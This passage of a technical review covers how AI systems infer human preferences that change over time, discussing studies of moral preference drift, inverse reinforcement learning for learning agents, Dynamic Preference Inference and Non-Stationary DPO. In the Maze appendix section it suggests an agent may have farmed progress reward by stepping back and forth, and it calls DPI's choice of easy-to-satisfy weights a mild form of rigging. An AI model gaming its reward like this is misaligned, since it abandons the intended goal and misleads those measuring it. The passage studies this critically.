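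Errors that increase as a model ages are better evidence of changed preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, errors grew significantly with distance from the training session for three of the four training sessions. In a regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate starts at about 24% in the least stable group and 14% in the most stable, then rises by roughly 6 and 3 percentage points over the next 200 questions. Most of the gap between the groups is there from the start, so inconsistency seems to have mattered more than drift over this period.

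The study recorded hypothetical choices by laypeople over less than two weeks, and nothing in it gave participants a reason to change their minds between sessions. The results don't show how far moral preferences drift in a year, or how transplant doctors' judgement changes after they have lived with the consequences of earlier decisions. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. The people who came back at least twice may also differ from the majority who didn't.

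### People who are still finding out what they like

Some apparent noise is exploration. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles and report how satisfied they were after each choice. With unfamiliar styles, 61.5% of choices went against the person's own best prediction of what they would enjoy, compared with 44.7% with familiar styles. When someone tries a new style to find out whether they like it, an observer that sees only the choice may wrongly record an error, or a taste the person doesn't have.

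In theory, learning can be distinguished from a change in preference. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) states a martingale condition that if someone is learning about a fixed taste and updates correctly, their valuation today equals the average of what it might be tomorrow. Suppose a traveller expects to value a direct flight at 5. A good first trip might raise this to 7 and a bad one might lower it to 3, but if the two are equally likely, the average stays at 5. If valuations rise predictably month after month, this kind of learning cannot explain the rise, and the preference itself must be changing.

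The condition is hard to apply to one person, because a single rise from 5 to 7 is consistent with either learning or a changed preference. It also assumes that people forecast without bias. Travellers who tend to underrate anything unfamiliar will predictably revise upwards, even though their tastes are fixed.

A person's choices can appear to depend on earlier ones even when the earlier choices had no effect on them. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, explain that earlier choices reveal something about a hidden preference, and if that preference persists, those choices help predict later ones. They also prove that models of this kind place testable restrictions on behaviour across periods, so a long enough record can at least rule out some explanations.

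An observer can do better if it knows how the person learns. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, adapt Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to this case. For each candidate reward function, the observer simulates a person who has that function but starts out ignorant. It then repeats these steps for every demonstration:

1. Work out how the simulated person would behave, given what they have learned so far.
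2. Check how probable the real person's actions are under that behaviour, and update the probability of the candidate.
3. Calculate the rewards that the real person would have received if the candidate were correct.
4. Let the simulated person learn from those rewards.

In their simplest example, a person chooses between two buttons. One gives an apple and the other a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps the fruit. If it swaps them half the time, the choice of button makes no difference, so an observer can't tell from an expert's choices which fruit they like. A beginner doesn't know this, so a beginner who likes apples becomes more likely to press the same button again after getting one. An observer can infer the preference from that change in behaviour.

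Giles and Chan also tested the method on a 5×5 grid with 25 candidate reward functions, so the correct one had a prior probability of 4%. The simulated person learned by trial and error. When the observer wrongly assumed an expert whose behaviour never changed, the correct function's probability was still barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The observer did about as badly when it wrongly treated an expert as a learner. But it did not need to know the exact learning rule. For one typical learner, it gave the correct function a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings. Learners revealed more than experts when choices were noisy (β = 2) but less when choices were reliable (β = 10).

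All of these people were simulated, and it is an open question whether real people learn in a similar way. The method also needs data on what happened to the person, not only on what they chose. If the traveller switched flights just after missing a connection, learning is a good explanation, but an assistant with only booking records would have no information about the missed connection.

### What an observer can recover without knowing how someone learns

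*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what is possible with weaker assumptions. In its setup, a person acts repeatedly, sees the reward each time and improves, while an observer sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function at every step.

In the first version, all the observer knows is that the person has no regret in the long run. Regret is the difference between the total reward from always taking the best action and the total the person actually received:

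Regret after T steps = T × R(*a\**) − [R(*a*₁) + … + R(*a*ₜ)], with *t* = T and *a\** the best action.

"No-regret" means this total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The person may learn in any way that achieves this.

The observer can then find the best action easily by predicting that whatever the person did last time is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, its losses are the same as the person's, one step later, plus at most 1 for the first guess. As the person's average loss approaches zero, so does the observer's. When there are several situations, the same method works separately in each.

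The observer cannot learn the rest of the reward function. Suppose a traveller books the cheap flight every time from the first day. The cheap flight might be worth 1 and the other two nothing, or all three might be worth a third each. The traveller has no regret in either case and the bookings are identical, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of the two reward functions. The distance between them is 0.82, so in the worse case the observer's error averages at least 0.41 per booking, or 41 in total after 100 bookings and 82 after 200. More data of the same kind will never help. An assistant in this position can book the right flight until the cheap one is full, but then has no basis for deciding what to do.

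In the second version, the person is a Boltzmann learner, who makes Boltzmann choices based on a current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate converges on the truth. The person still chooses less rewarding options at rates that reflect their value, so the observer can infer the reward differences from how often each option is chosen. If 100 bookings split 67, 24 and 9, and β = 1, the logarithms of the ratios give reward differences of 1.03 and 0.98, compared with true differences of 1 and 1 in the original example.

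Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error of this averaging method shrinks over time. If the person's own total error grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error roughly halves with four times the data. The guarantee requires that the observer knows β and that every option has appeared at least once. It is weaker when the person rarely chooses some option, so a reliable chooser reveals less about the options they reject. With β = 3, for example, there is a 79% chance that the fast flight won't appear in 100 bookings.

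The paper also conjectures a guarantee for predicting how often a Boltzmann learner will choose each option. Unlike the proved bound, this guarantee would not get worse when an option is rare. Both versions of the conjecture, one for a single situation and one for many, appear to be still open.

The main limitation for an updating system is that both versions assume a fixed reward function for the person to discover. Averaging fails if that function changes. Suppose the traveller makes 50 bookings with the price-minded weights and 50 with the time-minded ones (β = 1 again). The bookings will divide into roughly 38 cheap, 24 middle and 38 fast flights, and the observer will infer that the traveller likes the cheap and fast flights equally and dislikes the middle one, which was never true. Giving old feedback less weight reduces the problem, but then the estimate rests on fewer bookings and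 is noisier.

### Choosing questions, and asking for reasons

Instead of waiting for informative choices, an assistant that can ask questions can use active learning, picking whichever question would be most informative given the answers so far. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when the respondent's preferences change partway through. The simulated respondents weighed up to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. After 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, some began to use only their most important feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights.

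Before the change, active learning was more accurate than asking random questions. Afterwards, whether it was more accurate depended on the number of features. With five features, the better of the two active methods, which was Bayesian, regained its lead within about 20 questions, even after a complete switch. With ten features and a late change, active learning often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Active learning had used the old answers to choose its questions, so outdated answers reduced its accuracy more.

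The Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the kind of noise. It held when the simulated respondents had fixed weights but made random errors in comparing the options, and mostly disappeared when their weights varied from one question to the next.

A learner that assumes preferences are fixed soon stops asking about them. A system that expects preferences to change should therefore repeat some of its questions, as the kidney study did with its six scenarios. Repeats can show that an answer has changed, but not why.

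To tell a changed preference from noise or learning, Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The case for this is strong, because a user who says "There's a funeral on Thursday" gives an assistant information it could not infer from any number of bookings.

Stated reasons can be unreliable too. At the end of the kidney study, participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports that these ratings differed most from the inferred weights in the two groups with the most stable answers. Those participants said that more features had mattered than the few their choices depended on. The difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05) and was not clear in participants' feature rankings or written descriptions. The participants were not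 necessarily wrong, because someone can consider a feature every time without it ever deciding the outcome.

These questions came once, at the end, and concerned the study as a whole. Nobody asked a participant why they had chosen patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday. Asking when the answer changed, with both answers on the screen, might separate fatigue from settled judgement, because a tired participant could retract the second answer, while one who had thought it over could defend it. Some people would presumably make up a reason on the spot, as they do with preferences, but the assistant could still check the reason against later choices. For example, a traveller who says that only the funeral mattered should go back to cheap flights for the holiday.

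## Inferring present priorities from context: Dynamic Preference Inference

An AI system can't always ask people for their reasons, because there may be no time or nobody available to answer. An assistant rebooking a cancelled flight at three in the morning may have only the situation to go on, such as how soon the trip is and what the remaining seats cost. It can still adapt without being retrained through context conditioning, in which a system's behaviour at deployment depends on an estimate of present priorities.

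### One policy for many sets of weights

Context conditioning often relies on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective after every action, perhaps one for price and one for speed. Preference weights then combine these rewards into a single number, as they did for the traveller's three flights.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training a separate policy for every possible set of weights would be wasteful, so researchers often train a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input alongside the current state. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw new random weights for each training episode and train the agent to perform well under them. After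 training, changing the weights should change the agent's behaviour. In one demonstration, an agent played Tetris for 500 steps with its weights split between dropping pieces quickly and completing combinations. The researchers then moved all the weight to rotating pieces, and after a short delay the agent began rotating them much more often.

Weighted sums can't enforce a strict priority, such as never giving up any safety for speed, and they miss some efficient compromises no matter how the weights are set.

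*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced an influential training method. Its motivating example is a voice assistant whose users want thorough answers for some tasks and brief ones for others. The method uses an envelope operator, with which the agent searches the behaviours it has learned under all sets of weights for the one that scores best under the current user's weights. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, this roughly doubled the average score compared with a method that learned from one set of weights at a time.

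Yang and colleagues also had agents infer hidden weights. The agent received only a total score on a new task and searched for the weights that would earn the most. When the task was to find food and only protein counted, the agent put 96% of the weight on protein after 15 attempts. The results were less reliable in Super Mario, where the agent put the most weight on the wrong objective in two of the five variants. In both cases the score came from outside the agent, so it carried information about what the task rewarded.

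Driving is a good example of a task during which weights can change. A driver who normally likes to make good time may care more about keeping their distance when a nearby car is weaving between lanes. Bıyık's (2022) thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, models how reward functions change and includes experiments in simulated driving. Its evidence is people's comparisons of possible robot behaviors.

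### From recent history to an action

Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, propose a system that infers its weights without asking anyone. They call it Dynamic Preference Inference, or DPI. Their opening example is a hungry person in a queue who waits patiently at first, then gives more weight to food and less to fairness as time runs out, and finally pushes in. DPI is meant to make this kind of adjustment at every step:

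1. A recurrent neural network, the encoder, reads the last few states of the environment (three in most of the experiments).
2. For each objective, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. A number drawn from each curve is called a logit and can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into weights by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total.
3. The agent draws eight sets of weights in this way.
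4. For each of the eight, another network called the critic predicts the future reward on every objective if the agent acts on those weights. The agent combines these predictions into one value, using the same weights.
5. The agent keeps the candidate with the highest value, and a preference-conditioned policy chooses an action from the current state and the chosen weights.

A wide spread in step 2 represents uncertainty about what matters, and makes the agent try more varied priorities.

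DPI chooses among candidates differently from the envelope operator of Yang and colleagues, although Cao and colleagues describe the two as exactly the same. The envelope operator takes the traveller's weights as given, whereas DPI scores each candidate by that candidate's own weights. Suppose the cheap flight scores 4 for price and 0 for speed, while the fast flight scores 0 for price and 3 for speed. If the traveller's weights are 0.25 for price and 0.75 for speed, the cheap flight is worth 1 and the fast one 2.25, so the envelope operator selects the fast flight. Now suppose DPI has two candidates. One pairs those same time-minded weights with the fast flight and scores 2.25, and the other pairs price-minded weights (0.75 for price and 0.25 for speed) with the cheap flight and scores 3. DPI adopts the price-minded weights because they allow the higher score.

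The effect is limited, because all eight candidates come from the encoder's distribution and may be close together. But if the weights were meant to represent a person's wishes, favouring those that are easiest to satisfy would be a mild form of rigging.

### What the training optimises

The policy and the critic learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if the results were better than the critic predicted, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. DPI compares results with predictions separately for each objective, then combines the differences using the weights it chose in step 5. Training reduces the critic's loss, which counts two errors equally, the error in its predictions for the individual objectives and the error in the weighted total.

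The encoder has a separate loss with three terms. The main one comes from variational inference, a way of approximating a probability distribution that is too hard to calculate exactly. Training maximises

β × (average of ω · G) − KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

Here ω is the list of weights and G is the list of returns, the agent's estimated future reward on each objective. ω · G is the sum of the returns, each multiplied by its weight. β, set to 1, controls how strongly returns affect the weights. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The prior for each logit is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so without other evidence, the encoder should treat the objectives roughly equally.

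The directional alignment term is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the weights and the returns. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Cao and colleagues say this term discourages the agent from putting weight on objectives it can't currently achieve. The remaining term, self-consistency, is the squared distance between the weights the encoder predicts and the candidate the agent selected. It keeps the two close and has a coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for alignment.

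### Three tasks with sudden events

In the simplest task, Queue, the agent either waits or cuts ahead at each step. It receives separate rewards for progress, time, fairness, energy and meeting its deadline. Cutting ahead uses energy and may bring a fairness penalty. During an episode, a crowd may arrive, service may slow down, or the agent may suddenly lose energy.

In Maze, the agent has up to 200 steps to cross a grid between opposite corners. It gains a point for moving closer to the goal and a bonus for arriving before the deadline. It loses points for each step, for using energy and for entering hazardous cells. A deadline shock removes 30% of the remaining time, a hazard surge adds a new dangerous region, and an energy drought doubles the cost of each step. The agent can see its time, its energy and the nearby hazards.

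The third task modifies HalfCheetah, a standard two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged runner. It rewards speed, gentle motor use, and conserving energy. The events shorten the deadline, increase the reward for speed by half, or double the energy cost.

These are small experiments. Training a DPI agent on Maze takes 150,000 steps, or about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

### Results against the other agents

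Cao and colleagues compared DPI with several simpler agents. One had fixed weights that favoured progress and the deadline, and another switched its weights at random. A heuristic agent used hand-written weights for different types of event. The envelope agent used the Q-learning version of Yang and colleagues' method, with rules supplying the weights for each event. The table shows average return (the total reward in an episode) and the percentage of episodes in which the agent was served or reached the goal.

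| Agent | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −24.24 | 17.25% | −223.55 | 0.00% |
| Fixed weights | −4.19 | 10.05% | 16.15 | 1.12% |
| Random weights | −4.29 | 11.43% | −23.66 | 0.01% |
| Heuristic | −1.60 | 10.05% | −3.65 | 0.00% |
| Envelope | −3.54 | 25.10% | 10.36 | 0.01% |
| DPI with Q-learning | 3.74 | 29.09% | 27.35 | 42.94% |
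| DPI with PPO | 10.34 | 39.95% | 30.16 | 59.04% |

DPI has the best figure in every column, with a large lead in Maze (59% to 1%). But the agents it was compared with are not strong, since a random agent succeeded more often in Queue than three of the trained ones.

The learning algorithm also explains some of the difference. Q-learning estimates the value of each action directly, and PPO appears to suit these tasks better. When DPI also uses Q-learning, its lead over the envelope agent in Queue falls from about 15 percentage points to 4, which is within the reported margins of error. In Maze, DPI still leads by 43% to almost nothing.

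In Queue, DPI also recovered faster in the first eight steps after an event. The fixed-weight agent did moderately well on this measure because it kept collecting reward without completing the task.

When Cao and colleagues removed the prior, the alignment term and the self-consistency term one at a time, the agent earned less just after an event in each case. It also did worse when the encoder saw only the current state, though histories longer than about nine states brought little improvement. They describe DPI as fairly robust to the size of the two extra loss terms, but halving the weight on alignment reduced success in Queue from 40% to 30%. None of these variants keeps the encoder's memory but drops the preference weights. That comparison would show whether DPI benefits from inferring priorities or just from remembering what happened recently.

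The Dense Oracle, which receives the event signals, does better still. It updates its weights by rule at each step, increasing them for the deadline as it approaches and for hazards as they intensify. It succeeded in 49% of Queue episodes and 63% of Maze episodes. In HalfCheetah it succeeded almost every time, compared with 81% for DPI and 53% for an envelope agent with PPO. Someone who knows how priorities should respond to events can apparently write better rules than DPI learns, at least for these tasks, although the oracle's results in Queue varied widely.

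The HalfCheetah result is also puzzling because the encoder receives the runner's joint positions and movements but not its rewards, deadline or remaining energy. Cao and colleagues describe events that change the reward and the rules for ending an episode but not the physics of running, so the encoder's input would look much the same whether or not an event had happened. DPI may have learned a set of weights that works reasonably well across all conditions, which would be useful but would not be inference about what matters now.

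### Returns as evidence about priorities

The value learners described earlier drew their evidence from a person's choices, comparisons or words. DPI, which has no person to observe, uses its own returns as evidence. It assumes that the likelihood of a set of weights ω is proportional to exp(β ω · G).

This formula resembles Boltzmann choice, but it doesn't divide by the total for all the options. That division compares the chosen action with the alternatives, which is what makes a choice informative. Suppose every available action would return 6 for progress and −2 for hazards. Someone's choice among them would reveal nothing about their priorities, because every set of weights predicts it equally well. Yet DPI's formula makes putting all the weight on progress *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as putting it all on hazards. Cao and colleagues omit the division because they explicitly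 assume that the total doesn't depend on the weights. Under that assumption, the formula measures which objectives are going well rather than what someone wants.

The prior moderates the effect. With returns of (6, −2), β = 1 and logits z₁ and z₂, the most probable logits are the ones that maximise

6ω₁ − 2ω₂ − (z₁² + z₂²)/2

Since the two weights sum to one, setting the derivatives to zero gives z₁ = 8ω₁ω₂ and z₂ = −8ω₁ω₂. The solution is z₁ ≈ 0.93 and z₂ ≈ −0.93, which makes the weight on progress about 0.87 and the weight on hazards about 0.13. Reversing the returns reverses the weights. Only the difference between the returns matters, so adding 100 to both would not change the weights. The paper's settings also include a multiplier of 0.1 on the KL term. If training applies it, the prior has less influence and the larger weight rises to about 0.98.

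Suppose the agent's returns are 3 for progress and −1 for hazards. The same calculation gives hazards a weight of 0.21. A hazard surge then changes the return on hazards to −5. The difference between the returns is now 8, as before, and the weight on hazards falls to 0.13. Taken literally, the main term in the loss would make the agent give hazards less weight because there are more of them. The oracle's rule gives them more weight, and the oracle performs better.

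Something similar could happen in Queue. An agent that cuts ahead gets a low return on fairness, and the loss uses that low return to push the agent towards giving fairness less weight, which makes it more likely to cut again. Psychologists might recognise this pattern in people, but few users would want an assistant to behave this way.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless report that the agent avoided hazards more after a surge, and they illustrate this with a Maze episode in which it changed route. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can change its route without changing its weights. Suppose the weights stay at 0.8 for progress and 0.2 for hazards. A short route worth 6 for progress beats a long one worth 4, by 4.8 to 3.2. If the surge then adds a hazard penalty of 12 to the short route, its value drops to 2.4 and the agent takes the long one. The policy observes the hazards directly,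 so it can learn to do this without the encoder.

How the loss changes the weights also depends on what the agent does. Once the agent has learned to avoid hazards, its return on them is close to zero, so the loss pushes their weight down less. The calculation therefore describes one term in the training and may not predict the agent's final weights. Measuring the weight on hazards just before and after a surge would show which way it moves.

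### A score that resembles the training target

As evidence that the inferred weights are meaningful, Cao and colleagues report the cosine similarity between these weights and the rewards the agent is receiving. The similarity is consistently positive for DPI and rises sharply after events, whereas it is negative for the random, heuristic and envelope agents.

This is nearly the same quantity as the alignment term in the loss. The loss uses estimated future returns and the reported score uses immediate rewards, but these will often point the same way. A high score for DPI therefore partly confirms that its training worked, and the other agents had no comparable training.

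The score can also be low for sensible weights. In Maze, the rewards for time, hazards and energy are never positive, so putting more weight on them tends to lower the similarity. With rewards of 6 for progress and −2 for hazards, weights of 0.87 and 0.13 have a similarity of 0.89. Swapping the weights, as a cautious agent might in a dangerous place, gives −0.17. The oracle's rule for hazards would therefore tend to score as poorly aligned.

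De las Heras Molins and colleagues found a related problem when they used cosine similarity to compare an agent's weights with the returns it later earned. They tested a preference-conditioned agent against agents that never received the weights. In the game Snake, an ordinary PPO agent scored 0.783, the same as the conditioned agent. The conditioned agent scored higher in Tetris and in a team battle game, but only by 0.06 to 0.08.

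They propose a rank correlation instead, which is close to 1 if increasing the weight on an objective reliably increases its reward. For the three objectives in Tetris, the correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In Snake, the correlation for avoiding death was 0.96, but for eating the remains of other snakes it was −0.66, so the agent tended to get less of that reward when the weight on it was higher.

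The same test would suit DPI. An experimenter could overwrite the inferred weights mid-episode, as in the Tetris demonstration, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If raising the weight on hazards doesn't make the agent more careful, calling that weight a priority is misleading. Good performance alone can't show that the weights act as priorities, because a capable agent may be pursuing a different goal from the intended one, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

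### What a single fixed reward can do

In an appendix to the DPI paper, Cao and colleagues tested whether the agent needs weights that change. They trained one PPO agent on the same weighted return they used to measure performance, and another only on success, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Neither agent infers preferences.

| Agent | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
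|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on return | 15.01 | 0.98% | 85.55 | 0.05% |
| Trained on success | −5.64 | 46.91% | −15.28 | 61.13% |
| DPI | 10.34 | 39.95% | 30.16 | 59.04% |
| Dense Oracle | 14.41 | 49.27% | 40.33 | 62.92% |

The agent trained on success slightly beat DPI in Maze. Each figure comes from 2,000 test episodes, 200 for each of ten training runs, so at this success rate chance alone gives a margin of about two percentage points. The paper's own margins of 0.1 points or less look too small for a yes-or-no outcome. The Maze result is probably best treated as a tie, but the 7-point difference in Queue is harder to attribute to chance.

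This changes what the 59% to 1% comparison with fixed weights shows. One of the fixed weightings already available puts all the weight on the deadline objective. That is close to rewarding success, because the deadline objective gives a bonus only for finishing in time. So a fixed objective can work fairly well under these events, but the one Cao and colleagues chose for their baseline did not.

They also make a narrower claim, that no fixed weights give both a high return and a high success rate. The appendix is consistent with that. The agent trained on success had a poor return in both tasks, while the one trained on return almost never finished. DPI did reasonably well on both measures, which is an advantage if both matter.

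It would also be useful to compare DPI with an agent that has a single reward for both, such as the weighted return plus a large bonus for success. If that agent matched DPI, these tasks would give little reason to infer weights. If it performed much worse, the case for DPI would be much stronger than it is with the current baselines.

The return of 85.55 is odd because it is more than twice the oracle's, yet the reported success rate is 0.05%. The reward for progress may explain this. The Maze rules give a point for each move towards the goal, and the paper describes no penalty for moving away, so an agent could collect points by stepping back and forth as long as it didn't finish. Either way, return is a doubtful measure of performance in a task whose purpose is to reach the goal.

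### Whether the goal changed or only the means

The goal in Maze always stays in the same corner. A deadline shock leaves less time to reach it, a hazard surge makes some routes worse, and an energy drought makes every step use more energy. Like the traveller's funeral, these changes in circumstances call for a new plan, but nothing suggests that anyone's preferences have changed. The evaluation is consistent with this, since it uses the same weights to calculate return and the same definition of success before and after an event.

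Cao and colleagues argue that priorities have to change because no fixed weights work in all conditions. They trained Queue agents with many weightings, some in normal conditions and some in those after an event. Weights that balanced progress and the deadline well in one setting balanced them poorly in the other.

But the weights in these experiments seem to be settings that help an agent pursue a fixed goal. If they defined the goal, it would make no sense to say that they had stopped working. An agent that cares only about fairness, and waits its turn until its energy runs out, has done as well as it can by its own weights. Calling this a failure requires another standard, such as being served in time, and that standard is the same before and after the event.

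In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's proxy also changes while the human's preferences stay constant, but the human chooses the proxy that would help most. DPI tends to choose the weights under which it expects to score well, which can be quite different from the weights that would help most.

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate setting priorities from acting on them. Their agent's environment is a 3×3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. Every action uses energy, and the game ends when the energy runs out or the agent asks for help. One network has already learned to act under any weighting of two objectives, collecting fruit and keeping up energy. A second network learns to set the weights from the current state and is rewarded only for surviving another step.

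The weights came to depend heavily on the situation. In 93% of the states where the agent gave nearly all the weight to fruit, there were no batteries left to collect. The agent survived for 14.97 steps on average, compared with 12.88 for the best fixed weights. Its goal was always survival, and only the priorities that served this goal changed.

The advantage over simpler methods was modest. A hand-written rule, which favoured energy while any batteries remained and fruit afterwards, lasted 14.53 steps. An agent trained directly on survival, with no weights in between, lasted 16.00. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between this agent and theirs to the first network, since the second can only choose among behaviours the first has already learned. In return, an observer can read the weights to see what their agent is prioritising. Their agent also collected 1.37 pieces of fruit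 per game, while the one trained directly on survival collected almost none.

One event in the DPI experiments does look more like a change of goal. The speed surge in HalfCheetah raises the reward for speed by half, as though someone had begun to care more about it. It is also one of the events that the encoder apparently cannot detect, because the runner's body moves the same way whatever the reward is. Likewise, a system that reads only the situation will miss that the traveller has come to value an afternoon at home, because nothing about the airport, the fares or the calendar need have changed.

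A system can adjust its weights to a change like this if the person provides some of the evidence. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) do this for a robot that moves around people indoors, in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*. A model that handles images and text describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting and whether anyone is present. When a user comments on the robot's behaviour, a language model turns the comment into a written rule for that kind of situation, such as keeping further from people in crowded places. Another language model then combines the stored rules with the current scene to set the weights for a preference-conditioned policy. Sethuraman and colleagues tested the system's components, ran a user study and tried the system on real robots, and they report that it reliably captured what users meant.

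In this design, the context determines which of the user's rules apply. The user can also read and correct the rules, which is much harder with an encoder's bell curves. But the robot depends on being told when preferences change. If a user who once asked for more space no longer minds and doesn't mention it, the old rule stays in the robot's memory and keeps setting the weights.

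## How language models are updated when preferences change

Outdated evidence is as much a problem for chatbots as for the robot with its stored rules. Most of what a language model has learned about people's preferences comes from feedback given before its release. A developer can retrain the model on newer feedback, which changes its behaviour for everyone. Alternatively, the model can stay as it is and receive evidence about the current user during use, through examples, the conversation itself or a memory of earlier conversations.

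### Why old feedback has to lose weight

Suppose an assistant is estimating how many dollars the traveller would pay to shorten a trip by an hour. The true amount moves up or down at random each month with a variance of 1, so typically by about a dollar. Each month's booking gives a reading of the amount, with a noise variance of 6, so it is typically off by about $2.45. The standard way to combine such readings is a Kalman filter, which engineers also use to track moving objects. It repeats three steps:

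1. Add the drift variance to the uncertainty left after the last reading, because the amount may have moved since then.
2. Divide this new uncertainty by the sum of itself and the noise variance. The result is the weight of the new reading.
3. Move the estimate that fraction of the way towards the reading, and reduce the uncertainty by the same fraction.

If the uncertainty is 2 at the start of a month, it rises to 3. The weight is then 3/(3 + 6), or 1/3, and the uncertainty falls by a third, back to 2, and never gets any lower. If the estimate is $20 and the next booking suggests $26, the new estimate is $22, no matter how many bookings came before.

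If the true amount never changes, step 1 adds nothing and each new reading gets less weight than the one before. The table compares the two cases, both starting from no prior knowledge.

| Reading | Weight with drift | Uncertainty left | Weight without drift | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.54 | 3.23 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4th | 0.37 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 10th | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
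| 100th | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

When each new reading gets a constant weight of 1/3, each older reading counts two thirds as much as the one after it. A reading from ten months ago has less than 2% of the newest one's weight. Noise in the readings accounts for 1.2 of the remaining uncertainty of 2, and movement since the older readings accounts for 0.8. Giving older readings even less weight would reduce the uncertainty from movement but increase the uncertainty from noise.

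If the amount is drifting and the assistant averages 100 readings equally, the variance of its error is about 33, when the right weights would give 2. Keeping a weight of 1/3 when nothing is changing adds less error, with a variance of 1.2 instead of 0.06. To choose good weights, the assistant needs to know roughly how large the drift and the noise are, and the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues showed how hard it is to separate them.

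### Discounting old comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to train a language model on comparisons between replies. It skips the separate reward function that Christiano and colleagues used and reads a reward off the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, a) = τ log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives reply *a* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability before this training. The number τ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose τ = 1, and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved the probability of another. Their rewards then differ by log 4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer the first reply 80% of the time. Training adjusts the model until such predictions fit the recorded comparisons.

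DPO gives a comparison from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so any change in preferences between the two looks like noise in the labels. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant, Non-Stationary DPO, for comparisons with timestamps. It uses a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which keeps the usual formula but lets each reply's reward depend on the time *t*.

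The aim is to learn the reward at the present time T from comparisons that are all older. Non-Stationary DPO multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest time step (t = T − 1) counts in full, one from the step before counts γ times as much, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO. The Kalman filter's weights follow the same pattern once they settle, with γ = 2/3 in the traveller's case.

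### What the regret bound guarantees

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the method can lose. Regret here means the expected reward at time T that the trained model gives up compared with the best available policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features that describe a reply. B is a ceiling on the total change in preferences, counting every step along the way. The bound applies when γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so more drift calls for steeper discounting.

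The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning it scores each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. The features and weights must be bounded, and the replies in the data must vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. Every time step must supply a similar number of comparisons. The designers must also know B in advance, although they don't need to know when or how the preferences changed. The theorem is only a rough guide to how the method behaves on a full language model, which is not log-linear.

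Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, whereas comparable bounds for fixed preferences need only four times as much. The bound shrinks only if B doesn't grow too quickly. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B and n both grow in proportion to the number of time steps. The bound then grows like n^(1/4), so more data makes the guarantee worse. In the filter example, the actual error levels off at 2, so the bound probably overstates the error under steady drift, but it correctly indicates that the error doesn't vanish. The theorem is most useful where preferences changed for a while and then settled.

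### Experiments with simulated drift

In a small synthetic test, Son and colleagues generated 20 comparisons for each of 100 time steps. The true weights on eight features stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, rotated to new values during the second and stayed there for the last. Non-Stationary DPO predicted more than 80% of new comparisons correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94 for this amount of drift. Ordinary DPO did worst. Training on only the latest 33 steps eventually worked about as well as Non-Stationary DPO but took longer, and longer windows that included data from the period of change did worse.

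The larger experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023. In one of them, an automatic reward model called PairRM labelled the earlier comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. The test used ArmoRM's labels. With γ = 0.95, discounting shifts the balance between old and new labels considerably:

| Change of labeller | Share of comparisons with new labels | Their share of the weight at γ = 0.95 |
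|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 50% | 93% |
| Step 66 | 35% | 84% |
| Step 81 | 20% | 65% |

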